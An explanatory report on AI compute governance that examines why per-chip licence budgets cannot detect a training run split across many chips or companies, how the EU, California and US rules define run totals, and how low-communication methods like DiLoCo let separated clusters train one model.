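# Splitting a large AI training run across many licensed chips: why per-chip compute budgets miss it and how run totals could be established

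## What a per-chip compute budget measures

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, it uses. Developers train the largest AI models on AI chips (accelerators), processors that do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps over a large body of data. The run total is all the FLOP used to train one model, summed over every chip involved.

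Some laws impose duties once the total compute used to train a model passes a threshold. One proposal for enforcing such thresholds is to require a licence for each chip that allows a set number of operations, after which the chip would stop working. But a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capabilities, is trained on thousands of chips working together, so a single chip's budget doesn't show whether the whole run has passed the threshold.

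### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the total compute of a training run above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and puts extra duties on its developer. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

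Governments care about what a model can do and how dangerous it might be, and compute serves as a proxy for both. The proxy is reasonable because capability has grown with compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, and that GPT-4 used roughly a million times as much as the first GPT model of 2018. A compute threshold is also practical because it leaves nearly everyone alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for additional scrutiny and notes that only a few companies can do runs of that size, and only once or twice a year.

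Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on what developers report about their own compute, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking those reports.

Some proposals go beyond reporting and would require several parties, such as a group of governments, to consent before a frontier-scale run could start. The argument comes from nuclear weapons, where requiring more than one party's consent means that one party's mistake or malice is not enough to cause a disaster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies this argument to training runs, but also warns that every party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress. It calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Ansari also rates it as speculative, since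 nobody has built a prototype or settled basic matters such as what happens when a signatory does not answer. Any version of the rule would still need someone to establish that a run is, or will be, large enough for it to apply.

### Offline licensing, step by step

Two reports from January 2024 set out the idea of offline licensing: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. As O'Gara and colleagues summarise it, the RAND scheme combines a licence that grants an amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and throttling that starts when the licence runs out.

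In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest per-chip compute budget he could think of. A manufacturer might deliver it as an update to a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware.

1. The issuer, say a national regulator, writes a small file for one chip. The file contains that chip's device ID, a licence number and an allowance, which in Petrie's example is 10^15 clock cycles. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds.
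2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and is not an older version without the licensing code.
3. The chip looks in its memory for a licence and tests it. The device ID must match its own, so that an owner cannot use one licence on thousands of chips. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, so that the same file does not work twice. The signature must fit the regulator's public key, a copy of which sits in the firmware.
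4. If the licence passes, the chip records its number in memory that an outsider cannot easily alter, adds the allowance to its meter, and works normally.
5. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

This is called "offline" because the check doesn't need a network connection. An owner whose chips have no internet access could collect the device IDs and email them to the regulator.

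Petrie counts clock cycles rather than FLOP because every AI chip can already track them, they represent time in use, and he wanted to switch chips on or off rather than finely control what they do. At about 1.8 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, 10^15 cycles last a little over six days. The RAND proposal lists other things a meter could count, including multiply-accumulate operations, energy drawn and data moved to memory. In the RAND design, according to Ansari, a chip without a valid licence slows to 1% of its performance instead of stopping.

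Firmware alone is weak protection against someone with physical access and good equipment. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposed building the check into the silicon, as thousands of tiny security blocks spread over the chip. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block lets through. He estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the chip.

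Both designs can divide the authority to issue licences among several parties. The firmware version could require signatures from several regulators, or from some fraction of an approved group, such as two thirds, and the hardware version allows for a quorum of key holders. Petrie suggests this mainly for security, since a thief who stole one key could not use it alone. The arrangement resembles the multiparty consent described above, but signing a chip licence approves a number of cycles on one chip. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the parties sign the workload itself, and chips begin processing only when all the signatures are present. A clock-cycle meter receives no information about which workload the chip is running.

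### Whether any chip on sale does this

Nobody has shown an AI chip on sale in 2026 that enforces a compute budget in this way, but many of the parts exist. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 describes firmware verification and protection against rollback to older versions, which Petrie says are most of what his firmware design needs. The H100 also has performance counters for FLOP, memory accesses and traffic between chips, though Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because Nvidia built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware. Intel already sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock certain functions of a chip.

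Estimates of the remaining work have varied considerably. In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year. CNAS estimated that hardening the hardware would take leading firms 18 months to four years of serious effort. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", citing the lack of working prototypes, and added four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

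Nvidia has denied having anything of the sort. Business Standard, in *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*, quoted the company in December 2025 as saying "There is no kill switch." The software Nvidia was then introducing reads data from the chips and cannot write back to them. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, it collects figures on utilisation, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, and operators were free not to install it. Nvidia now says it will require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool so that US Commerce Department audits can verify which chips they have and where, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool does not set a compute budget for each chip.

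### Thirty thousand chips

Suppose that the engineering works, and that every chip has an honest FLOP meter that nobody can tamper with. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training does not keep a chip at its rated speed, so take 40% as the average. One chip then does

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days at that rate. A developer with 30,000 chips could finish it in 97 days, and each chip's meter would then show about 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

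Now let the same 30,000 chips spend the same 97 days on other work at the same average speed. The meters cannot tell these cases apart:

| Use of the 30,000 chips over 97 days | Count on each chip | Largest run total |
|---|---|---|
| One training run on all of them | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Four separate runs on 7,500 chips each | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| A thousand unrelated jobs on 30 chips each | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |

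The top row passes the 10^26 threshold, the middle row passes only the European threshold, and the bottom row is a hundred times below the European one. The rows differ in which chips exchanged results with each other, and that is not a property of any one chip. More accurate meters would not help, because these meters are already perfect.

Changing the size of the budget doesn't solve the problem. An H100 in constant use at 40% for five years would do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.06% of the threshold, so any budget that leaves a chip useful for ordinary purposes is more than a thousand times smaller than the run total that the rule regulates. An issuer could stop the 97-day run by setting the budget below 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP and refusing renewals. But that would also stop all thousand small jobs, and a developer with 60,000 chips would still finish under the cap because it would need only half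 as much from each chip.

This matters because some proposals rely on the budget to do more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI development, holds that finite budgets ensure that training runs above a certain scale are possible only with renewed approval. This is literally true. With Petrie's licences of 10^15 cycles, each chip in the example would need about 16 over the 97 days, and the developer would have to request some 480,000 in all. But the thousand small users together would request the same number, with the same contents, so the requests alone give the regulator no basis for a decision about a run. Petrie does allow for an application form with fields for the owner, purpose and location, but a stated purpose is a declaration by the developer, the kind of evidence that thresholds already rely on.

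O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to suffer less than other hardware mechanisms if developers learn to train one model across many separate clusters. They are right about switching chips off, since an unlicensed chip stops wherever it is and whatever it is connected to. For enforcing a compute threshold, however, licensing suffers less only because it never measured the size of a run. That measurement requires knowing which chips took part, a requirement O'Gara and colleagues identify when they discuss signed reports of training compute. A verifier can know that the reports are complete only if it knows which devices belonged to the cluster.

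### Adding up the budgets of one licensee

Per-chip budgets are still useful, most clearly as a way to halt computation. If a new model turned out to have dangerous capabilities, regulators could withhold new licences from all chips and wait for the existing budgets to run out, without needing to know any run totals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes a similar point about monitoring in general, that monitoring every chip individually does not become less effective merely because dangerous models come to need less compute. However, the regime it describes also includes inspectors, network measurements and the rerunning of declared workloads, and these, rather than the monitoring of individual chips, would show what the chips were doing together.

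Budgets can also support a real, if loose, statement about run totals, provided the issuer keeps a ledger. Every licence goes to some licensee, the person or company that holds the chip. If the issuer adds up all the allowances it has granted to one licensee, then for any run that used only that licensee's chips,

run total ≤ FLOP done on all the licensee's chips ≤ sum of the licensed budgets.

The inequality holds no matter how the licensee arranges the work. If a company has 10,000 H100s licensed for 90 days, the chips can do at most 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP even at full rated speed. The issuer can therefore rule out a 10^26 run on those chips in that period without knowing anything about the company's projects. For a small or medium-sized licensee, this is a strong result that takes little effort to obtain.

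The ceiling holds only if the sum covers the whole life of a run. After a second period of 90 days, the same company's ceiling would be 1.5 × 10^26, above the threshold. Owners might also save up licences from earlier periods, so Petrie proposes that chips prove they have used their old licences before the regulator grants new ones. Other errors are safe because they overstate the work done. In the firmware design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when someone switches it off, so the owner may do less work than the licences permit. If the meter counts clock cycles, the issuer has to assume that each cycle did as much arithmetic as the chip can manage. For the 30,000 chips above, that gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that took 10^26.

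The issuer learns less from the sum as the licensee gets bigger, so the ceiling is least useful for the companies that can afford frontier training. A licensee with a million H100s at 40% passes 10^26 FLOP in under three days of normal operation. Much of that work is not training. It may be inference, which means running finished models for customers, or ordinary scientific computing. The training itself may be split among dozens of models and abandoned experiments. Which of these belong to one run is partly a legal question.

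An issuer could try to subtract the work that is not training. Ansari cites software classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against users who disguise their workloads. Even a perfect classifier would show only that chips were training, so two runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the same site would give the same total as one run of 10^26 FLOP.

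The inequality no longer covers the run once the chips belong to more than one licensee. Suppose three companies each hold 10,000 chips and train one model together for the same 97 days. Each company's chips do about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The issuer could add the three sums to get the run's total, but only if it already had a reason to group those three companies. Adding up everyone's sums would not help, because the world's AI chips together pass 10^26 FLOP all the time.

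Adding up compute by licensee also requires the issuer to know who the licensees are, and CNAS lists chip ownership tracking among the things that on-chip mechanisms would need to support them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. A licensing scheme should trace more of them, because someone would have to apply for a license for every working chip. But the applicant may not be the one who trains the model. For rented chips, the applicant would normally be the cloud company, whose total would combine the compute used by all its customers.

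Splitting the authority to sign licences among governments can make this harder. If all the governments in an agreement co-sign every licence, each can keep the full ledger. If each government licenses only the chips on its own territory, and the three companies are in three countries, each regulator will have complete and accurate records, but only of one company at a third of the threshold.

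## What counts as one training run, and how a run can be divided

To add up the compute of several companies that train one model together, a regulator has to know which computation belongs to that model. Developers build a large model in stages. In pre-training, usually the first big stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times and learns from a score on each attempt. Some developers also train partly on synthetic data, which another model generates, or merge the weights of several models into one.

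A rule that counts only pre-training gives a smaller total than one that counts every stage. The definition of a run also determines whether training that is cut into pieces still legally counts as one run.

### How three rules define the total

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the cumulative computation used for training. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider (the Act's term for the company answerable for a model) should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

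The guidelines count much more than pre-training compute. If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. If it merges models or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute that went into those weights. The guidelines do not list reinforcement learning by name, but their general rule clearly covers it, because any compute that directly contributes to weight updates counts.

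The provider may leave out compute used to test the finished model, to run experiments that only informed its staff, and to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. It may also leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, the compute used to train the larger model does not count either.

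Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer had published the synthetic data, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. A meter on a chip could not detect the difference, because the chips did the same arithmetic in both cases.

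The Commission accepts two ways of estimating the total. The first multiplies the number of chips N, the seconds they ran L, their peak speed H and their average utilisation U:

C = N × L × H × U

The earlier example of 30,000 chips running for 97 days used the same calculation. The formula has no term for location or ownership, so 10,000 chips in each of three countries give the same result as 30,000 in one building. An honest developer can therefore report a divided run easily, but an outsider checking the report has to establish N, the number of chips, which is harder to see when the run is divided.

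The second method starts from the model. For a large dense language model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, the guidelines give

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, weights) and D the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out at about 10^26 FLOP, whichever chips did the work. An inspector with access to the finished model could count P. But D is still the developer's own figure, and the formula leaves out the cost of generating synthetic data.

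Estimates may be off by 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, then keep tracking the total in case later work pushes the model over the threshold.

Everything that the provider does to a model from the start of pre-training, or that others do on its behalf, counts as work on the same model. If a consortium trains the model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission assesses each case. The three companies in the earlier example, each with a third of the compute, would therefore normally share one total.

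Under an indicative test, an independent company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the original developer stayed below the threshold and the second company is not a provider under this test. If the second company had been working for the first, the whole amount would count, so the same model, trained with the same computation, can fall above or below the threshold depending on a contract.

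California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. The total includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Reinforcement learning falls under fine-tuning or modification. The definition has no explicit rule for synthetic data or merged weights, and it does not depend on where the chips are.

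The revoked Executive Order 14110 used the same figure of 10^26 but had no rule about later stages. It also had a hardware threshold. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this as applying to a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. The order's provision on malicious cyber activity covered a model that took 10^26 operations only if its developer had trained it on such a cluster. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each would together have exceeded 10^20 operations a second, but neither would have met the condition.

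| | EU AI Act (10^25) | California SB 53 (10^26) | Executive Order 14110 (10^26, revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counted |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts | No express rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, but not the training of reward models | Counts as a modification | No express rule |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | No express rule | No express rule |
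| Merged weights | Count | No express rule | No express rule |
| Location of the chips | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Mattered for clusters and for the cyber provision |

The final version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, instead of adding it to the original run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

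Some systems fit none of these definitions well. Harned mentions a "mixture of agents", in which several language models answer the same question and build on one another's answers. Six openly available models combined in this way beat GPT-4o, which was then one of OpenAI's leading models, on one automated benchmark. The weights are never merged, so the EU's rule on combined weights does not obviously apply, and each model has its own compute total. Better measurement would not solve this problem, because it comes from counting compute per model.

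### Three forms of compute structuring

A developer may divide a run for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of power at one site. Dividing a run to avoid a rule is called compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large payment into smaller ones that each stay under the amount a bank must report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) distinguishes three forms.

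**Sequential parts.** The developer trains for a while, saves the partly trained weights, and continues from them in a new job, perhaps under another account or with another cloud provider. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP could consist of five jobs of 2 × 10^25, each on 30,000 H100s rented from a different company. At the speeds assumed earlier, each job takes about 19.5 days, so the whole run still takes 97 days, plus the time to move the weights four times. Seferis and Fist consider this the simplest and most economically feasible form, since the training hardly changes.

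A chip that worked on one of these jobs would show about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifth of what it would show in the undivided run. That count doesn't show whether the job started from random weights or from a partly trained model. If the developer owned all the chips and the issuer kept its ledger for the whole 97 days, the licensee's total would include the full 10^26 FLOP. If the developer rented the chips from five cloud companies, each company's total would include only 2 × 10^25 FLOP of the run. The developer is legally required to add the five jobs together, at least in the EU and California, but someone would have to discover that the jobs were connected, or the developer would have to say so.

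A run can be divided into parallel parts, with several groups of chips working at the same time. Each group holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and periodically exchanges updates with the others. Suppose four cloud companies each supply 7,500 H100s for 97 days. Each group does 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and together they do 10^26.

As in the earlier table, the count on each chip would be the same for this run as for four unrelated ones, and so would the sum for each cloud company. The EU and California definitions would again give 10^26 for the joint run and 2.5 × 10^25 for each unrelated run. The physical difference is that the groups in the joint run exchange updates, so evidence of the run total has to come from the traffic between the groups or from records of who was using the chips.

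Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider parallel structuring significantly more feasible than it used to be, because newer training methods let the groups communicate far less often. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also distinguish runs with a central coordinator from runs in which a community contributes computing power without one. Nobody had achieved a fully decentralised run when they wrote. Such a run would be hard to fit under the EU's consortium rule, under which the coordinator is usually the provider.

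Seferis and Fist concede that their detection method fails if the parts need to exchange almost nothing. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of the network, the experts, handle different tokens. A developer might train the experts independently and join them at the end with some fine-tuning. Seferis and Fist note that the published experiments were not comparable in scale to frontier training. If the approach did work at that scale, the guidelines would still clearly require an EU provider to add up the compute behind all the combined weights, even though network traffic would offer little evidence that the parts belonged to one run.

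A developer might also disguise training as another workload, such as answering customers' queries or simulating the weather. Seferis and Fist call this masking. They argue that it can only add activity, because it does not reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that training needs.

If they are right, masking either leaves a FLOP counter's total and a licensee's sum unchanged or perhaps raises them. So the ceiling that an issuer can calculate from its ledger still holds, but masking makes it harder to lower that ceiling by subtracting work that is not training. Masking does not affect the definitions of cumulative compute, because whether a workload contributed to the model does not depend on what it looks like.

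However, training does not need a fixed amount of communication, which weakens this argument. Even if masking can only add to a run's signature, a developer can shrink the signature without disguising anything by adopting a training method that uses less bandwidth.

The forms of division can be combined, and the parts can be small. Seferis and Fist would therefore start looking at individual jobs at 10^24 operations where the legal threshold is 10^26. A developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than a hundred parts to keep each one below 10^24.

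### Why post-training divides more easily

Post-training is the work done on a model after pre-training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is much better suited to scattered hardware than pre-training is.

During pre-training, the model makes predictions for a known piece of text (a forward pass). Each forward pass is followed by one backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. Separate groups of chips have to share the resulting updates to stay synchronized, and a full set of updates is about as large as the model.

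In reinforcement learning, the model first writes many attempts at a problem, one token at a time. The developer updates the weights only after a scoring procedure has rated the attempts. Kryś and colleagues say that the ratio of forward to backward passes can easily reach 1,000 to 1. The chips that write the attempts never calculate updates and send back only the text and its scores.

Attempts take far less data to send than updates do. Kryś and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that can run on a single high-end Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for a model of that size would be about 1.3 terabytes. A thousand attempts of 5,000 tokens each, at four bytes per token, would be 20 megabytes. The machines that write the attempts also need large new copies of the weights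 as training goes on, but a machine can keep working with a slightly old copy while the next one arrives.

A developer could therefore use thousands of machines with ordinary internet connections to write the attempts, including some outside any licensing scheme for AI chips. The updates would still happen on a smaller, well-connected cluster. It is less certain that the results would be good. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-2, a model post-trained on decentralised hardware, which seemed in later tests to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the cause was decentralisation or a more general flaw in reinforcement learning.

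Run totals are hard to establish for reinforcement learning because the model writes its attempts through inference, the same operation it uses to answer customers. A counter registers forward passes in both cases, and a classifier that looks for training would have little to detect. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, so on a natural reading of the Commission's guidelines they count towards the total, including the failed ones. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, more of the total they must count by law comes from work that looks like serving customers.

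### Whether thresholds are worth keeping

Some critics conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued for this in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after the veto of SB 1047.

Ball's main argument applies even if developers hide nothing. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers, and legislators have to raise it to exempt the small ones. But developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Each time legislators raise the threshold, they exempt models as capable as those that worried them a few years before. He adds that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, gained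 ability from compute used after training, and that SB 1047 would probably not have covered the first of them.

Ball thought divided training makes this worse. If a rule requires data centres to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid identification can see how small to make the pieces. He did not know whether a run could be split across data centres with different owners, or across different kinds of chip. He expected progress anyway, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from it.

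Pistillo and colleagues accept much of this. They write that training compute does not track all the risks of AI, does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be, and could become less informative as algorithms improve. They argue that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way of updating it. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training. The evaluations that follow are meant to show whether a model is dangerous.

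The EU's threshold works more or less this way. A provider above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. This is a good answer to Ball's point about efficiency, because an imprecise threshold can still work as a filter if someone reviews the models above it and occasionally some below it.

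Using compute as a filter for further scrutiny is a much weaker answer to the problem of divided runs. The filter needs the run's correct total, and if a run of 10^26 FLOP appears as four unrelated runs, the further scrutiny never starts. Pistillo and colleagues say one merit of compute is that regulators can verify it after training. Under the present rules, regulators mostly can't, because, as Ansari found, the rules rely on self-reporting.

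Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a more practical defence. It argues that a frontier run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that it is hard to imagine a company spending that much while lying to the government, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. This is persuasive for large, established companies, which have a great deal to lose, but less so for a government that trains a model in secret. It also doesn't cover a developer who has no need to lie because a definition leaves a gap, as the one in Executive Order 14110 did for clusters spread over two data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent evasion.

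How much a missed total matters depends on what the threshold is for. If the rule requires tests before a model's release, regulators can still examine the model when it appears, whatever its developer said about compute, and the Commission can use its power to designate models. But if the rule requires approval before training starts, there is no model to test yet, so the regulator has to rely mainly on the projected run total.

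## How separated groups of chips can train one model

Groups of chips that train one model in parallel usually each hold a full copy of it, called a replica, and must periodically combine their replicas into one model. How often they do this and how much data they send each time determine whether the groups must share a building or can be in different countries and have different owners.

### Averaging at every step

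The ordinary method is data-parallel training. It works in steps, and a large run takes many thousands of them.

1. All replicas start the step with identical weights.
2. Each replica makes predictions on its own batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how changing that weight would change the error.
3. The replicas exchange their gradients and take the average.
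4. Each replica adjusts its weights using the average. All of them make the same adjustment, so they are identical again.

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into an adjustment. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. Because the replicas had the same weights when they calculated their gradients, the average of those gradients matches what one replica would have got from all the batches together, so splitting the work this way does not harm the model.

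Exchanging gradients at every step takes a lot of traffic. A gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so at four bytes per number, each replica of a model with 72 billion parameters has to send 288 gigabytes at every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual interval between exchanges at a few hundred milliseconds. Data centres can support this because their internal links are very fast. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives speeds of up to 3.2 terabits a second for links between machines in a data centre, compared with 0.5 to 4 gigabits a second for the internet connections available for its training run.

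Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an extreme example. If sites with home connections of 60 megabits a second trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last about 5,000 years.

### Letting the replicas train alone

The way around this is to let each replica take many steps before it contacts the others. Researchers had tried versions of this for years. Federated averaging, from 2017, trains a model on many phones without collecting their owners' data. Rahman traces the version for separate processors, local SGD, to a 2019 paper by Sebastian Stich. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of adjusting the weights against the gradient, one batch at a time.) DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication")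 is Google DeepMind's adaptation of the idea to language models.

Suppose there are M replicas, and each takes H steps alone. (In the Commission's formula H was a chip's speed; here it counts steps.) One round of DiLoCo goes like this:

1. Each replica copies the shared weights, θ.
2. Replica m takes H training steps on its own data with AdamW and ends up with its own weights, θ_m.
3. It subtracts its final weights from its starting weights. The result, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, is the pseudo-gradient. The next steps treat it as if it were a gradient, although it sums up the whole of the replica's local training.
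4. The replicas exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them: Δ = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. An outer optimiser updates the shared weights, θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ), and every replica starts the next round from θ_new.

The simplest outer update subtracts Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the replicas' weights. This is federated averaging. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running memory, v, of earlier rounds. With the constants that Douillard and colleagues settled on, the usual form of the update is

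v_new = 0.9 × v + Δ

θ_new = θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

A single weight might start a round at 1.00, and four replicas might move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The pseudo-gradients are then 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, which average 0.09, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.91. With Nesterov momentum, if earlier rounds left the momentum v at 0.05, v_new is 0.135 and the new weight is about 0.85. This moves the shared weight further than any replica did, because the earlier updates went in the same direction. In the DiLoCo experiments, plain averaging performed poorly and Nesterov momentum worked best.

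DiLoCo is not exactly equivalent to training in one place, because the replicas have different weights after the first local step and drift further apart until the next exchange. If the replicas exchange after every step (H = 1) and use plain SGD, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data-parallel training. If they exchange nothing until the end, it amounts to training separate models and merging them once.

The first DiLoCo experiments used small models, with 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main one, eight replicas of a 150-million-parameter model exchanged updates every 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.02 for DiLoCo and 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same compute and 500 times the traffic (lower perplexity means better text prediction). Spending the same compute on eight times as many steps with small batches gave a better perplexity than either, 14.72,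 but training took eight times as long.

The method also tolerated slow or unreliable connections. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and when half of the exchanges failed at random, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Extra replicas helped less and less beyond eight. The researchers pointed out that leading models of the time were about a thousand times larger than theirs.

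### Smoother traffic and no waiting

DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the remaining traffic comes in bursts, during which the chips sit idle. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addressed this by dividing the weights into fragments. Each fragment still gets an outer update every H steps, but the updates are staggered. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the replicas exchange one fragment at each step. For the 72-billion-parameter model, a fragment would be about 12 gigabytes before compression. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late. A short delay barely affects quality.

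The replicas in Streaming DiLoCo still have to keep pace with one another, so one broken machine can hold up the run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. Each group of chips, which they call a learner, trains continuously and never waits for the others. A central program, the syncer, collects the fragments:

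1. Each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has completed since it last received a given fragment.
2. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, which can be as low as one, and then a little longer in case others are nearly ready.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported and averages their changes, giving more weight to those that processed more tokens. Any learner that is offline has a weight of zero.
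4. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

The syncer, which joins the learners into one run, only does simple arithmetic on the weights, so it runs on ordinary processors (CPUs). A scheme that licenses only AI chips would therefore not cover the machine it runs on.

The learners can also differ. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two types of Google's TPU chips in one run, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and got about the same quality as when all learners waited for each other. Another test started with four learners and at times used 16, finishing in 62% of the time with the same total compute. The Commission's first formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, so for a run like this a developer would have to apply it to each learner separately. An inspector who counted the chips on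 one day could be wrong by a factor of four.

The researchers compared eight learners with data-parallel training on dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found matching benchmark scores. Sixteen learners did slightly worse in tests on the smallest model. The researchers also simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. In that simulation, the learners spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for data-parallel training that could drop its broken parts. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

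### Compression and error feedback

Replicas can also send smaller updates through quantisation, which uses fewer bits for each number. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, using four bits instead of 16 raised the error on held-out text by only 0.09%. Two bits raised it by 32%, and one bit by 83%.

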